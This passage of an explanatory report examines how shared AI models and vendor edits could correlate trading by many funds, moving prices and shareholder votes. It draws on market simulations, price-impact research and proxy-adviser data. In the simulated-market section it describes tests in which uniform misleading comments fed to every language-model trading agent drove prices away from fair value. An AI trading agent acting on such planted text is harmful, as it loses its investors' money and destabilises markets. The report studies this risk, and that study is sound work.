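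The researchers gave seven models 64 invented trading situations, five times each, and averaged each model's answers. The situations differed in the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap and subtracted that response from the trades. If an asset trades at $100 and its fair value is $120, some buying is a sensible response to the $20 gap. The researchers then compared what remained, such as extra buying because the price had been rising, for all 21 pairs of models.

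Suppose that N models have remainders with the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they spread around their average. Let ρ be the average correlation between two models, which is 0 if their remainders are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. The variance of the models' average is then:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part gets smaller as N grows. The second part doesn't contain N, so adding models can't reduce it. Ross and colleagues call this second part a floor.

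They measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Adding models can reduce only the remaining 0.011. With eight models, that part falls to 0.011 / 8, or about 0.0014, so the total variance is about 0.011 including the floor. If the models were independent, the total would be 0.021 / 8, or about 0.003.

| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if independent |
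|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

So adding a second model helps a good deal, but adding an eighth barely helps. By this measure, eight models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that figure above 2.1. Wang and Saxena cite a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models that developers had tuned to people's preferences were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

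"Mistake" is too strong a word for some of what Ross and colleagues measured. Their calculation removes only the response to the price gap, so if two models both give sensible weight to analysts' opinions, their remainders will be correlated. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainders can include well-reasoned behaviour, so a fund would not want to eliminate them entirely.

More capable models were more strongly correlated with each other, but coming from the same company made no detectable difference. The company result rests on very little data. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so if the seven compared came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company. The most capable model on the list was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and several others were small, cheap models. If correlation keeps rising with capability, the models that funds use in late 2026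 are even more strongly correlated, but that is an extrapolation.

### Similar mistakes and a common shift

An edit to a shared prompt changes the agents' usual behaviour. Correlated mistakes are a different problem, in which models vary together around their usual behaviour, buying too much in one situation and selling too much in the next. If an edit makes every agent sell a little more, the average agent sells more by the same amount, whether there are ten agents or ten million. The variance formula doesn't measure this shift, because adding a constant to every value leaves the variance unchanged. Ross and colleagues' floor would be 0.010 both before and after the edit.

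Suppose that 1,000 funds use the same product, and that each fund's orders in a carmaker's shares typically vary by €10,000 from day to day. If those variations are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total varies by only about €316,000 (€10,000 times the square root of 1,000). The vendor then makes an edit that leads every fund to sell €1,000 more. No client would notice, because the change is only a tenth of its fund's normal variation. Together, though, the funds sell an extra €1 million, about three times the usual variation in their total.

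If the funds' variations had a correlation of 0.48, their total would vary by about €6.9 million, and the extra million would be hard to spot even for someone who could see every order. The edit would still cause the same amount of selling. Correlated mistakes can therefore hide a common shift without causing or reducing it.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve economists, reaches the related conclusions that an AI model shared by many agents creates a minimum level of risk that adding more agents can't reduce, and that a bad update acts as a shock to all of them at once. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, so they don't indicate how large such a shock would be in a real market.

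A mixture of models helps against an edit that reaches only one of them. If a quarter of the money in a market follows a model and its developer releases a bad update, the average shift is a quarter of what it would be if everyone used that model. A mixture helps much less when the change is in data that all the models read.

Ross and colleagues tested a change of that kind in a simulated market with one asset, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents received an imprecise estimate of that value. Some participants were language models and the rest traded at random. Without any misleading text, the price stayed closer to fair value as the share of language models increased, because the models behaved alike and were mostly right.

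The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in every round, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower one. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. With neutral comments, every order had pushed the price towards fair value. With the misleading comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42%, which is worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

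The test was harsh because all eight comments agreed and were repeated every round, and the agents had no analyst or colleague to contradict them. Real news is seldom so uniform, although a vendor's own feed could be. Each simulated market also used a single family of models, so the experiment didn't show whether a mixture would have limited the damage. Ross and colleagues argue from their mathematics that a mixture wouldn't have helped much, because it removes the tendencies shared within one family but not those that all the agents acquire from the same environment.

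Different models can react differently to the same market. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, ran 50 agents on each of four models. Each agent had $100,000 in pretend money and traded at live prices for seven days in October 2026. All 50 agents on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Ten of the 50 had no contact with any other agent, and five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second after the market opened.

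Among agents without contact on the other models, five of ten on DeepSeek V4 Pro and two of ten on Grok 4.6 bought TSMC. The agents on GPT-6.1 Sol kept an average of 82% of their money in a fund that tracks large American companies. The rush into TSMC would have been smaller in a market with all four models than in one with Opus alone. The Opus portfolios also differed from one another, even though the agents bought the same share. Outside the index fund, two Opus agents without contact had on average only 18% of their money in the same holdings.

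### Wording can change which models trade

A mixture of models protects a market only if the different models trade. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that the wording of a news item can affect which models trade. The researchers simulated markets with 15 agents, five running small models from each of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and varied the text of an announcement while keeping this mixture the same.

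In one experiment, a company announced that it was cutting a fifth of its workforce. Half of the markets received only the facts, while the other half also received an explanation of the consequences and remarks about how traders were reacting. Each version ran in 30 markets, so every family had 150 opportunities to trade on the announcement.

| Model family | Traded, facts only | Traded, with explanation | Buys minus sells, facts only | Buys minus sells, with explanation |
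|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.0% | 74.7% | +21 | +112 |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 40.0% | −62 | −42 |
| Llama | 18.0% | 15.3% | −13 | −15 |
| All | | | −54 | +55 |

The Mistral agents never sold in either version. The longer text mainly led them to trade more, rather than changing their opinion of the company. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, which was enough to turn overall net selling into net buying. The installed models were evenly mixed in both cases, so counting them would not have revealed this shift.

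Adding interpretation to a second announcement, about a company issuing new shares, changed which models traded just as much but barely changed the overall balance of buying and selling. Qwen's share of orders rose by 48 percentage points and Llama's fell by 61. But Qwen's extra selling offset more buying by Mistral and less selling by Llama, so net sales rose only from 26 to 29. The same kind of edit can therefore reverse the direction of trading or leave it unchanged, depending on which models it prompts to trade and whether those models tend to buy or sell.

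The longer texts in these two experiments may have contained new information, since a remark about what other traders believe conveys more than tone. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore ran a larger study of six new events, with a plan fixed in advance. Both versions of each announcement stated the same facts, but one added a favourable comment and an unfavourable one. On average, this moved 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% in a repeat study with different wording.

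Together, the two comments reduced net buying in all six events under both wordings, even though they might seem balanced. In the main study, net buying fell from about six shares per market to roughly zero. The families that gained and lost influence were the same under both wordings in only three of the six events. An editor could have predicted less buying, but often not which models would account for it. The comments also made the text longer, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of opinion.

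All three models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and a large fund is unlikely to trade on any of them. The finding matters more as a warning that a regulator that finds plenty of variety in the models funds have installed still won't know how varied their orders will be after a particular piece of news.

### Evidence that AI agents herd less than people

Several experiments have found that language models are less prone than people to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used language models to repeat a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Before each decision, participants learned what others had done and received a private signal, white for the high value or blue for the low value, that was right 70% of the time. Participants were herding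 if they made the same trade as the majority regardless of their signal.

Hansen and Lee gave the same choices to two Claude models, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the two main versions of the game, the AI agents traded according to their own signals in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The AI agents never herded. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in only roughly 5% to 6% of decisions, so the models had little room to improve on them.

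The models acted independently partly because they overlooked what earlier trades revealed. In one case, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it planned to buy on white and sell on blue. Taking the earlier purchases into account raised those values to 96 and 83, which made buying the better choice after either signal.

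Hansen and Lee then added an instruction that told the models when following the majority would be profitable. Herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions, and the average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A vendor that wanted better returns would have good reason to add such an instruction, which would then reach all its clients. The herding in this experiment made sensible use of other traders' information, but the result also shows that one edit can greatly change the behaviour that made the models look safe.

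Even a change in labels could alter how the models trade. Hansen and Lee found that the models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad news. After the colours were swapped, the figure fell to 50.8%, and in another 25% of decisions the models traded the wrong way on both signals. Trading screens in China commonly show rising prices in red, so a data supplier could make this kind of change without intending to manipulate trading.

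Low herding offers limited comfort for a more basic reason. Each participant in the game had its own signal, so an agent that trusted its signal would often act differently from its neighbours. But clients of one product may all receive the same news, figures and standing instructions. If their agents ignore the crowd and rely on that information, they can still make the same trade.

Other laboratory markets give mixed evidence on how varied AI traders are. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models kept prices near the asset's true value and produced fewer booms and crashes than people did, but their final results were more alike than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which used markets with six agents and fifty trading periods, found that behaviour varied widely across models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) gives less reason to trust AI traders' judgement.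 Its agents reproduced familiar human habits, such as expecting recent price movements to continue, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken such patterns through the prompt.

The strongest evidence that a shared model needn't produce identical decisions is a simulation the European Central Bank published in May. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund. If the economy was strong, the fund could survive any number of withdrawals, and if the economy was very weak, the fund would fail whatever the agents did. In between, each agent's best choice depended on what the others did.

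The researchers compared language models with Q-learning, an older kind of AI that starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error. The Q-learning agents all withdrew, even when the economy was strong, because failures during training had taught them not to stay invested. The language models never withdrew in a strong economy. When the economy was in the intermediate range, some withdrew and others stayed, although they were copies of the same model with the same instructions. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and the prompt gave no reason to expect one over the other, so the copies formed different beliefs about what the rest would do.

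The agents stopped disagreeing when the researchers gave each one its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy. Their beliefs became more similar, and they took the same action. A sentence in a vendor's prompt that favored one action might make them agree just as easily, though the researchers didn't test this.

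## How far could a simultaneous shift move prices?

A shared model affects a stock's price only through the orders its clients place. The amount traded is the product of three numbers: the assets whose managers follow the model, the change in the stock's target weight (its intended percentage of each portfolio), and the fraction of clients that act.

In a hypothetical case, funds with $2 trillion in assets follow one model, and an update cuts the target weight of one company by 0.1 percentage points. The funds sell $2 billion of its shares if they all act, or $500 million if funds with a quarter of the assets act. The company is worth $100 billion, investors trade about $500 million of its shares on a normal day, and the price typically moves by 2% a day.

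The $2 trillion figure is generous. Nothing in the public record suggests that one model sets the weights for close to that much money, although Norges Bank's fund alone is that large. The cut is also larger than it sounds, because unless the funds can sell shares short, they must own at least $2 billion of the company, or 2% of it, to sell that much. If the company made up 0.15% of their portfolios, they would be selling two-thirds of their holding.

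### The fall while clients are selling

Large investors split an order into many small ones and trade them over hours or days. Researchers who add the pieces back together find that the price moves, on average, by roughly

Y × σ × √(Q / V)

where Q is the amount traded, V is the normal daily volume, σ is the daily volatility and Y is a number near 1. In the example, Q / V is 4 and its square root is 2, so with Y equal to 1 the price falls by 2 × 2%, or 4%.

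Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, explains why the price impact of a sale grows with the square root of its size. Few investors are waiting to buy just below the current price, and their number rises steadily at lower prices. If selling one unit lowers the price by 1%, selling four units lowers it by 2%. The second half of a large sale therefore lowers the price less than the first half.

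The best evidence for the rule comes from Sato and Kanazawa's 2024 paper *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which covers every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across 2,299 measurements, the exponent averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method, and it varied barely more than chance would produce. This supports the view, long disputed among physicists, that the exponent is ½ for every stock. The multiplier Y is less settled. It averaged 0.84 in Tokyo, which would make the fall in the example 3.4%, while Bouchaud gives about 0.5 for American shares, which would make it 2%.

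A model update may lead funds to sell a company's shares even if it contains no news about the company. Other traders still seem to react to such selling in the short run. Capital Fund Management, the hedge fund firm where Bouchaud works, deliberately placed random trades in 2010 and 2011, and their short-term effect on prices was indistinguishable from that of its ordinary trades.

The rule also applies to the combined orders of many clients. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) studied about 7.7 million orders from American institutions and found that prices responded to the net total, however many investors it came from. A thousand funds selling $2 million each would therefore move the price as much as one fund selling $2 billion. If each order had its own square-root effect and these added up, the price would fall by 126%, which is impossible. Trading is anonymous,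 so the market can't tell the orders apart. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) identifies similar strategies as probably the main reason so many funds trade the same stock on the same day. A client that planned its own $2 million sale with the formula would expect to move the price by 0.13%, and might never learn why it had fallen by up to 4% instead.

The speed of the sale has no effect in the formula, because volatility and the square root of volume both grow with the square root of the number of days and so cancel out. But Bucci and colleagues found that the formula fits only orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. To stay within that range, the funds could sell at most $50 million a day, so the $2 billion sale would take at least 40 trading days. That may be too slow, because in Bouchaud's theory the square-root rule holds only until investors revise their views of what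 the share is worth, which he estimates takes between a few days and a few weeks. The sale is therefore too large for the rule at any speed, and the 4% figure is an extrapolation.

*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Bonart derives the square root from arbitrage, which is trade that profits from mispricing. If someone's orders moved prices predictably, other traders would exploit the pattern until it disappeared. The argument requires a strategy that has run long enough for others to adapt to it, and Bonart excludes one-off interventions. He also expects the theory to start failing once trading has pushed a typical stock 0.5% to 2% from its proper price.

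A 4% push spread over 40 days would be hard to detect, because the example's stock would typically move about 13% in that time for other reasons. In Bucci and colleagues' data, institutions' net orders explained only about a third of one percent of the variation in daily price changes.

### The fall that remains

Some of the fall fades after the selling stops. Economists describe the lasting part with a *price multiplier*, the percentage change in price when investors buy or sell 1% of a company's shares. The funds in the example sell 2% of the company, so a multiplier of 1 implies a lasting fall of 2%.

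| Share of clients that acts | Amount sold | Fall during the sale, Y = 1 | Fall during the sale, Y = 0.5 | Lasting fall, multiplier of 1 | Trading days at $50 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 40 |
| 50% | $1 billion | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 20 |
| 25% | $500 million | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 10% | $200 million | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4 |
| 1% | $20 million | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.02% | Less than 1 |

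The lasting effect shrinks in proportion to the amount sold, but the temporary effect shrinks much more slowly. If only a tenth of clients act, the price still falls almost a third as much during the sale as it would if all of them did, but the lasting fall is only a tenth as large.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) collects estimates of the multiplier. For single companies, studies of events such as a share's entry into an index give values of about 0.7 to 2.5. For the whole American stock market, Gabaix and Koijen estimate 5, with a range from 3 to 8. They explain this by rigid fund mandates. A fund that must keep 80% of its assets in shares has to buy shares when savers give it more money. Its purchases raise the value of what it already owns and of the market as a whole, and this continues until the market's total value has risen by 1 / (1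 − 0.8), or $5, for each dollar the fund set out to put into shares.

Few investors can trade against such a move. According to Gabaix and Koijen, hedge funds own less than 5% of the American stock market and brokerage firms less than 0.5%. They also report that hedge funds sold shares during the 2008 crisis, when others needed buyers. The multiplier is lower for a single company than for the whole market because investors can easily swap one carmaker's shares for another's.

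An update that affects a whole category of companies could therefore do more damage than one aimed at a single company. Suppose it steers the model away from heavily indebted companies, and the $2 trillion of funds cut their total weight in these companies by one percentage point, selling $20 billion of shares. If the companies are worth $2 trillion together, the funds have sold 1% of their value, and the price falls by 1% with a multiplier of 1 but by 5% with a multiplier of 5. Studies of categories such as small or cheap companies have found multipliers near 5. One used a change in how Morningstar, a research company, rates investment funds, which is about the closest this literature comes to a vendor's edit. Nobody seems to have measured the multiplier for indebted companies.

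Many economists would find all these numbers too high. Gabaix and Koijen asked two groups, 294 people in total, how much the market's value would rise if a fund moved $1 billion from bonds into shares, and the median answer in both was zero. In standard theory, a purchase that carries no information about profits should hardly move prices, because other investors will sell to anyone who overpays.

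In *Expectations and Inelastic Markets*, Bastianello (2026) argues that the price rise measured when a share enters an index reflects both the buying itself and a change in beliefs. Everyone knows about the addition, and investors may pay more partly because they expect a higher price later. A secret edit to a model would not change beliefs in this way, so index studies may overstate its effect. However, Bastianello also shows why investors may fail to correct a mistaken price. In her example for the whole market, a 1% fall in price leads investors to hold about 25% more shares if they learn nothing from prices, but only 1.8% more if they assume the new price is right.

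Bouchaud's theory offers a check on the 2% figure, because it predicts the multiplier from a stock's volatility and trading volume. If investors take a month to revise their views, his formula gives a multiplier of about 0.45 for the example, which means a lasting fall of 0.9%. Bouchaud gets roughly 1 for a slightly more volatile stock, but the formula as printed gives about half that. He suspects that the effect becomes much smaller after five years or more. A lasting fall of 1% to 2% seems a reasonable guess for the example.

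### When the orders arrive within minutes

The formulas leave out what happens when many clients sell so fast that buyers can't keep up. Wang and Saxena simulated that case. They first asked three small commercial models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) for 324 trading decisions each. In each case, the model held 300 shares in a company and saw their recent prices. In half the cases, it also saw an unsourced headline saying the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position.

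The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its position was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares.

Some models recognised famous hoaxes. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases after seeing the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, and its responses often identified the tweet as a known hoax. But it sold in 96% of cases when Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". A new hoax wouldn't be in a model's training data, so the model couldn't recognise it this way.

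Wang and Saxena then put agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100. Other traders bought below $100 and sold above it. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times, and sold its shares in a single order. The fake headline caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5% within the hour, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 300 or more, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. With 400 agents, the price fell by almost 10% on average and recovered within minutes, but by then the agents had sold much of their investors' stock near the bottom.

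Those 400 agents owned 120,000 shares, worth $12 million. When an ordinary seller in the same simulation sold that many shares over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. Most of the damage the agents did therefore came from how fast they sold. The same would presumably apply if they were following a vendor's instruction instead of reacting to a headline, since the simulated price depends only on the orders.

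American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% above and below its average over the last five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule and ran the headline test 300 times with 200 or 400 agents, and trading never paused. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so as the price fell, the average fell too and the band moved down.

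Three other controls worked better. The first froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the language model. The second capped each position and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The third made agents ignore a headline until a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents for the fake headline, the ten-minute sale, and a crash that started outside the agents, on the scale of the one in May 2010.

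| | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With the halt and the loss limits together, the agents no longer caused or deepened a crash. The second source did not help against the other two shocks, because the agents were reacting to prices in those cases. With loss limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

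The limit stopped an agent from trading but didn't sell its shares, which mattered a great deal. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells once losses reach 3%, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds. But the automatic halt also interrupted normal trading, 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini's.

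The simulated market was small. By the square-root rule, a $12 million sale would lower the price of the $100 billion company by about 0.3%. Wang and Saxena also simulated deeper markets and found that the number of agents needed for a crash grew in proportion to depth, reaching 1,500 in a market five times as deep. They compare this number to about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each agent would need $30,000 in the same share, and all would have to follow the same model's decisions, which seems a long way off. Such a crash is easier to imagine in the shares of a small company that suddenly becomes popular.

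### Evidence from fund filings

Real funds may already be trading more alike because of AI, but this is hard to establish. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, fitted a mathematical model to 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported to the securities regulator between 2013 and 2024. They conclude that AI makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger, so a 10% fall would become a fall of 11.8% to 15.4%.

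The model multiplies a shock by 1 / (1 − r), where r rises with the share of institutions that use AI, the correlation between their AI signals, and how strongly predictions influence the values they predict. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35.

The paper does not observe which managers used AI. It infers that about 70% did from the growing similarity of managers' portfolios, which is also the effect it uses AI to explain. As further support, it cites the number of regulatory filings that mention artificial intelligence, which rose from 196 in 2013 to more than 10,000 a year, but a company can mention AI without using it to trade.

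To test for causation, Meng and Chen combine the share of each manager's early portfolio in the 50 most widely held stocks with the later convergence of other managers. They treat a large share in those stocks as a sign of openness to technology, though it could equally mean that a manager follows an index or likes large companies. They adjust for both and run several further checks, but acknowledge that these can't rule out other explanations and call their causal evidence suggestive.

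The portfolios became more similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, and the overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. But this comparison ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so shared language models can't have caused the increase. A few technology companies also grew much larger in those years, which would have put the same stocks in many managers' top ten.

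Meng and Chen say AI makes markets less deep, meaning that a given order moves the price further, but in their equations an order moves the price less as more institutions adopt AI. The figures for price moves within a day also come from the model, not from market data. The 18% to 54% range therefore illustrates what could happen under certain assumptions, and it shouldn't be added to the estimates for the $100 billion company.

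Sabkha and Jbir reach a milder conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*. They built an index of AI adoption from the annual reports of large American financial firms and compared it with how closely those firms' share prices moved together from 2010 to 2025. Higher adoption was associated with stronger herding in downturns, particularly after 2017, and with less financial stress in normal times, but not with more herding on average. The index measures what firms write about AI, and the prices are those of the firms' own shares, so the study isn't direct evidence about how funds trade.

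### Arbitrage, timing and small positions

If an update makes a company's share price fall by 4% but its business hasn't changed, other investors can buy the shares cheaply. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, doubling the number of traders who bought below the true value prevented every headline crash with 200 agents, but none with 400. A professional can also limit the risk by buying shares in a carmaker whose price has fallen and betting against a similar one, which is much harder when a whole category of companies has fallen.

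Arbitrage works less well when traders do not know why a price is falling. A trader who sees steady selling and no news may suspect that someone else knows more, as in Bastianello's account of investors who learn from prices. The trader may also consult the same model as the funds that are selling, or read the same misleading commentary, as the agents did in the experiment by Ross and colleagues. A published release date or a well-known change of model would help arbitrageurs recognise the selling as uninformed.

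Staggering orders can also prevent crashes. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. The timing of real funds' trades varies far more, since one fund may rebalance daily and another after a quarterly committee meeting.

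The small size of the positions is probably the strongest protection at present. Suppose Robinhood's 150,000 customers with agent accounts each gave their agent $5,000, an illustrative figure, for a total of $750 million. If all the agents followed one model and it cut the company's weight by 0.1 percentage points, they would sell $750,000 of its shares and lower the price by less than 0.1%. If each agent sold a position worth 5% of its account, they would sell $37.5 million and lower the price by about 0.5%. But a $37.5 million sale would overwhelm the market for a stock that trades $1 million a day.

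### What a price move would be worth

Someone who caused a price move could profit by trading ahead of it, but the move would also affect the company. The most direct effect is on its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors to raise money. If the $100 billion company sells $5 billion of new shares after a 2% fall, it has to issue about 2% more of them, which further dilutes its existing owners. For a company that pays its investors 5% of its value every year, a lasting 2% fall raises their return to only about 5.1%, which would rarely stop the company from building a factory. Still, Gabaix and Koijen cite evidence that firms consider prices when choosing between issuing shares and borrowing, so a larger fall could change how a company finances itself.

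Even a temporary fall in share prices can matter when shares secure a loan. Suppose a founder has borrowed $5 billion against shares worth $10 billion, and the lender can demand more collateral once the loan exceeds 52% of the shares' value. A 4% fall in the share price would raise the loan from 50% of that value to just over 52%. The founder must then find cash or sell shares, and selling would push the price down further. The price might recover a week later, after the founder has already sold. If the loan were $3 billion, the same fall would not allow the lender to demand more collateral.

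Pressure on managers builds more slowly. Their pay often depends on the share price, and a persistently low one attracts takeover bids and complaints from shareholders. A single 2% fall is an ordinary day's movement, so managers would have little reason to change anything. They would have more reason if they learned how the model scored companies. If they found that a widely used model marked companies down for debt, for example, some might repay loans to improve their score, even if borrowing made sense for the business.

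Forcing a change through the price alone would take far more money. With a multiplier of 1, the model's clients would have to sell $10 billion of the company's shares to keep its price down by 10%, so they would already need to own a tenth of the company.

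## Could one change swing shareholder votes?

A fund that owns shares can vote at companies' annual meetings, where shareholders elect directors, approve the auditor and, in the United States, give an opinion on executives' pay (*say-on-pay*). Shareholders can also add their own proposals. A large investment firm may have to fill in ballots for thousands of companies, most in the same few months of spring.

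Because few firms can study that many ballots, firms pay a *proxy adviser*, a company that recommends how investors should vote their shares and often casts the votes for them. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) reports that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), with over 3,000 clients, and Glass Lewis, with about 1,300, together have more than 90% of the American market. Each can apply one set of rules to the ballots of many separate funds, much as a shared AI model might. Researchers have studied the advisers' effect on votes for years, so the advisers are the best available guide to what a change in a shared model could do.

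### Filling in the ballot

*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) uses records from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis covering about 25,000 funds and 31,000 American shareholder meetings from 2011 to 2017. The adviser's software filled in each ballot according to its recommendations and submitted it on a preset date, usually four days before the meeting, if nobody at the fund changed anything. Staff submitted only 36% of ballots by hand.

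The adviser bases its recommendations on a policy, a rulebook it revises every year. An edit to the standard policy, called the benchmark, changes the ballots of every fund that uses it. But about 80% of the funds had a custom policy, which could be anything from a slightly modified benchmark to a completely separate rulebook. Similarly, ISS has reported that custom policies applied to 86% of the shares it voted in 2022.

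Of the ballots that the software submitted automatically for funds without a custom policy, 95.4% matched the benchmark on every item, compared with 74.5% for funds with one. For funds with a custom policy, the share fell to 58.6% when the meeting included an environmental or social proposal. Editing the benchmark would therefore leave many clients' votes on the most disputed subjects unchanged, while a fault in the software that applies the policies could affect all clients.

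In 2024 Glass Lewis opposed a plan by the company AtriCure to shield its executives from some lawsuits, while ISS supported it. Lux and colleagues object that Glass Lewis imposed one view on all its clients, but many of those clients would have had their own voting rules. From 2027 Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single benchmark recommendation.

An adviser can also change its recommendations without editing its policy. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) found that by 2021 nearly 45% of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals called for case-by-case decisions, up from about 15% in 2010. Under such a guideline, the recommendation depends on the judgement of ISS's analysts.

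### How many votes does a recommendation move?

In 2026, pay packages at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, received 94.4% support on average when ISS backed them and 73.5% when it didn't, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). That gap of about 21 percentage points overstates ISS's influence if investors disliked the same packages for their own reasons.

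*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) separates the influence of ISS's recommendations from shareholders' agreement with them. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay closely only if its shareholder returns over one and three years were below its industry's median. Companies just below the median were nearly identical to those just above it, but their chance of a negative recommendation was 25% instead of 10%. Average support for their pay packages was also lower. Dividing this drop in support by the 15-point difference in negative recommendations shows that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. The drop itself must have been a little under 4 points.

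In 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, support no longer dropped at the median, which strengthens the case that ISS's recommendations had caused the earlier drop. The estimate applies only to pay votes in those two years at companies near the median. Malenko and Shen think it may hold more widely, because the raw gap in support between pay packages that ISS supported and those it opposed was about the same size and stayed stable over time.

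Choi, Fisch and Kahan, in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, estimate a smaller effect, 6% to 10% of votes, after accounting for facts about each company that investors care about. They attribute much of ISS's influence to the work it does gathering these facts for its clients. Larcker and Tayan (2024) reviewed the literature and concluded that nobody had established how large the influence is.

Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* compares how funds voted on the same proposals. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely to vote against that director than investors who didn't subscribe to ISS. The figure for Glass Lewis was 13 points. Some of this difference could come from funds choosing an adviser whose views they already share. But among funds that bought advice from both firms, those using ISS's voting software agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those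 using Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Many of these funds probably left the pre-filled ballot unchanged.

ISS had 48% of the assets under advice in 2021. If its clients became 20 percentage points more likely to oppose a director, roughly 10% of advised funds' votes would shift. That is closer to Choi and colleagues' estimate than to Malenko and Shen's, although votes on directors and on pay may work differently. Investors also influence advisers, since Shu found that advisers tend to change a recommendation after many investors have voted against it.

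### Voting without looking

Some investors follow their adviser on practically every vote, which is called *robovoting*. Shu (2020) estimated in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence* that the share of ISS's customers that robovoted rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. A 2021 study by the law professor Paul Rose, cited by Lux and colleagues, found 114 institutions with $5 trillion in assets that voted with ISS or Glass Lewis on at least 99.5% of items in 2020.

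That threshold is less strict than it sounds. About 95% of ballot items are routine, such as approving an auditor, and almost everyone votes the same way on them. An institution could therefore agree with its adviser 99.5% of the time while rejecting the adviser's view on a tenth of the contentious items. But Rose's method can also miss a fund that automatically submits ballots based on its own custom policy, and such a fund may still let the adviser's software vote without anyone checking, even though it doesn't follow the adviser's opinions.

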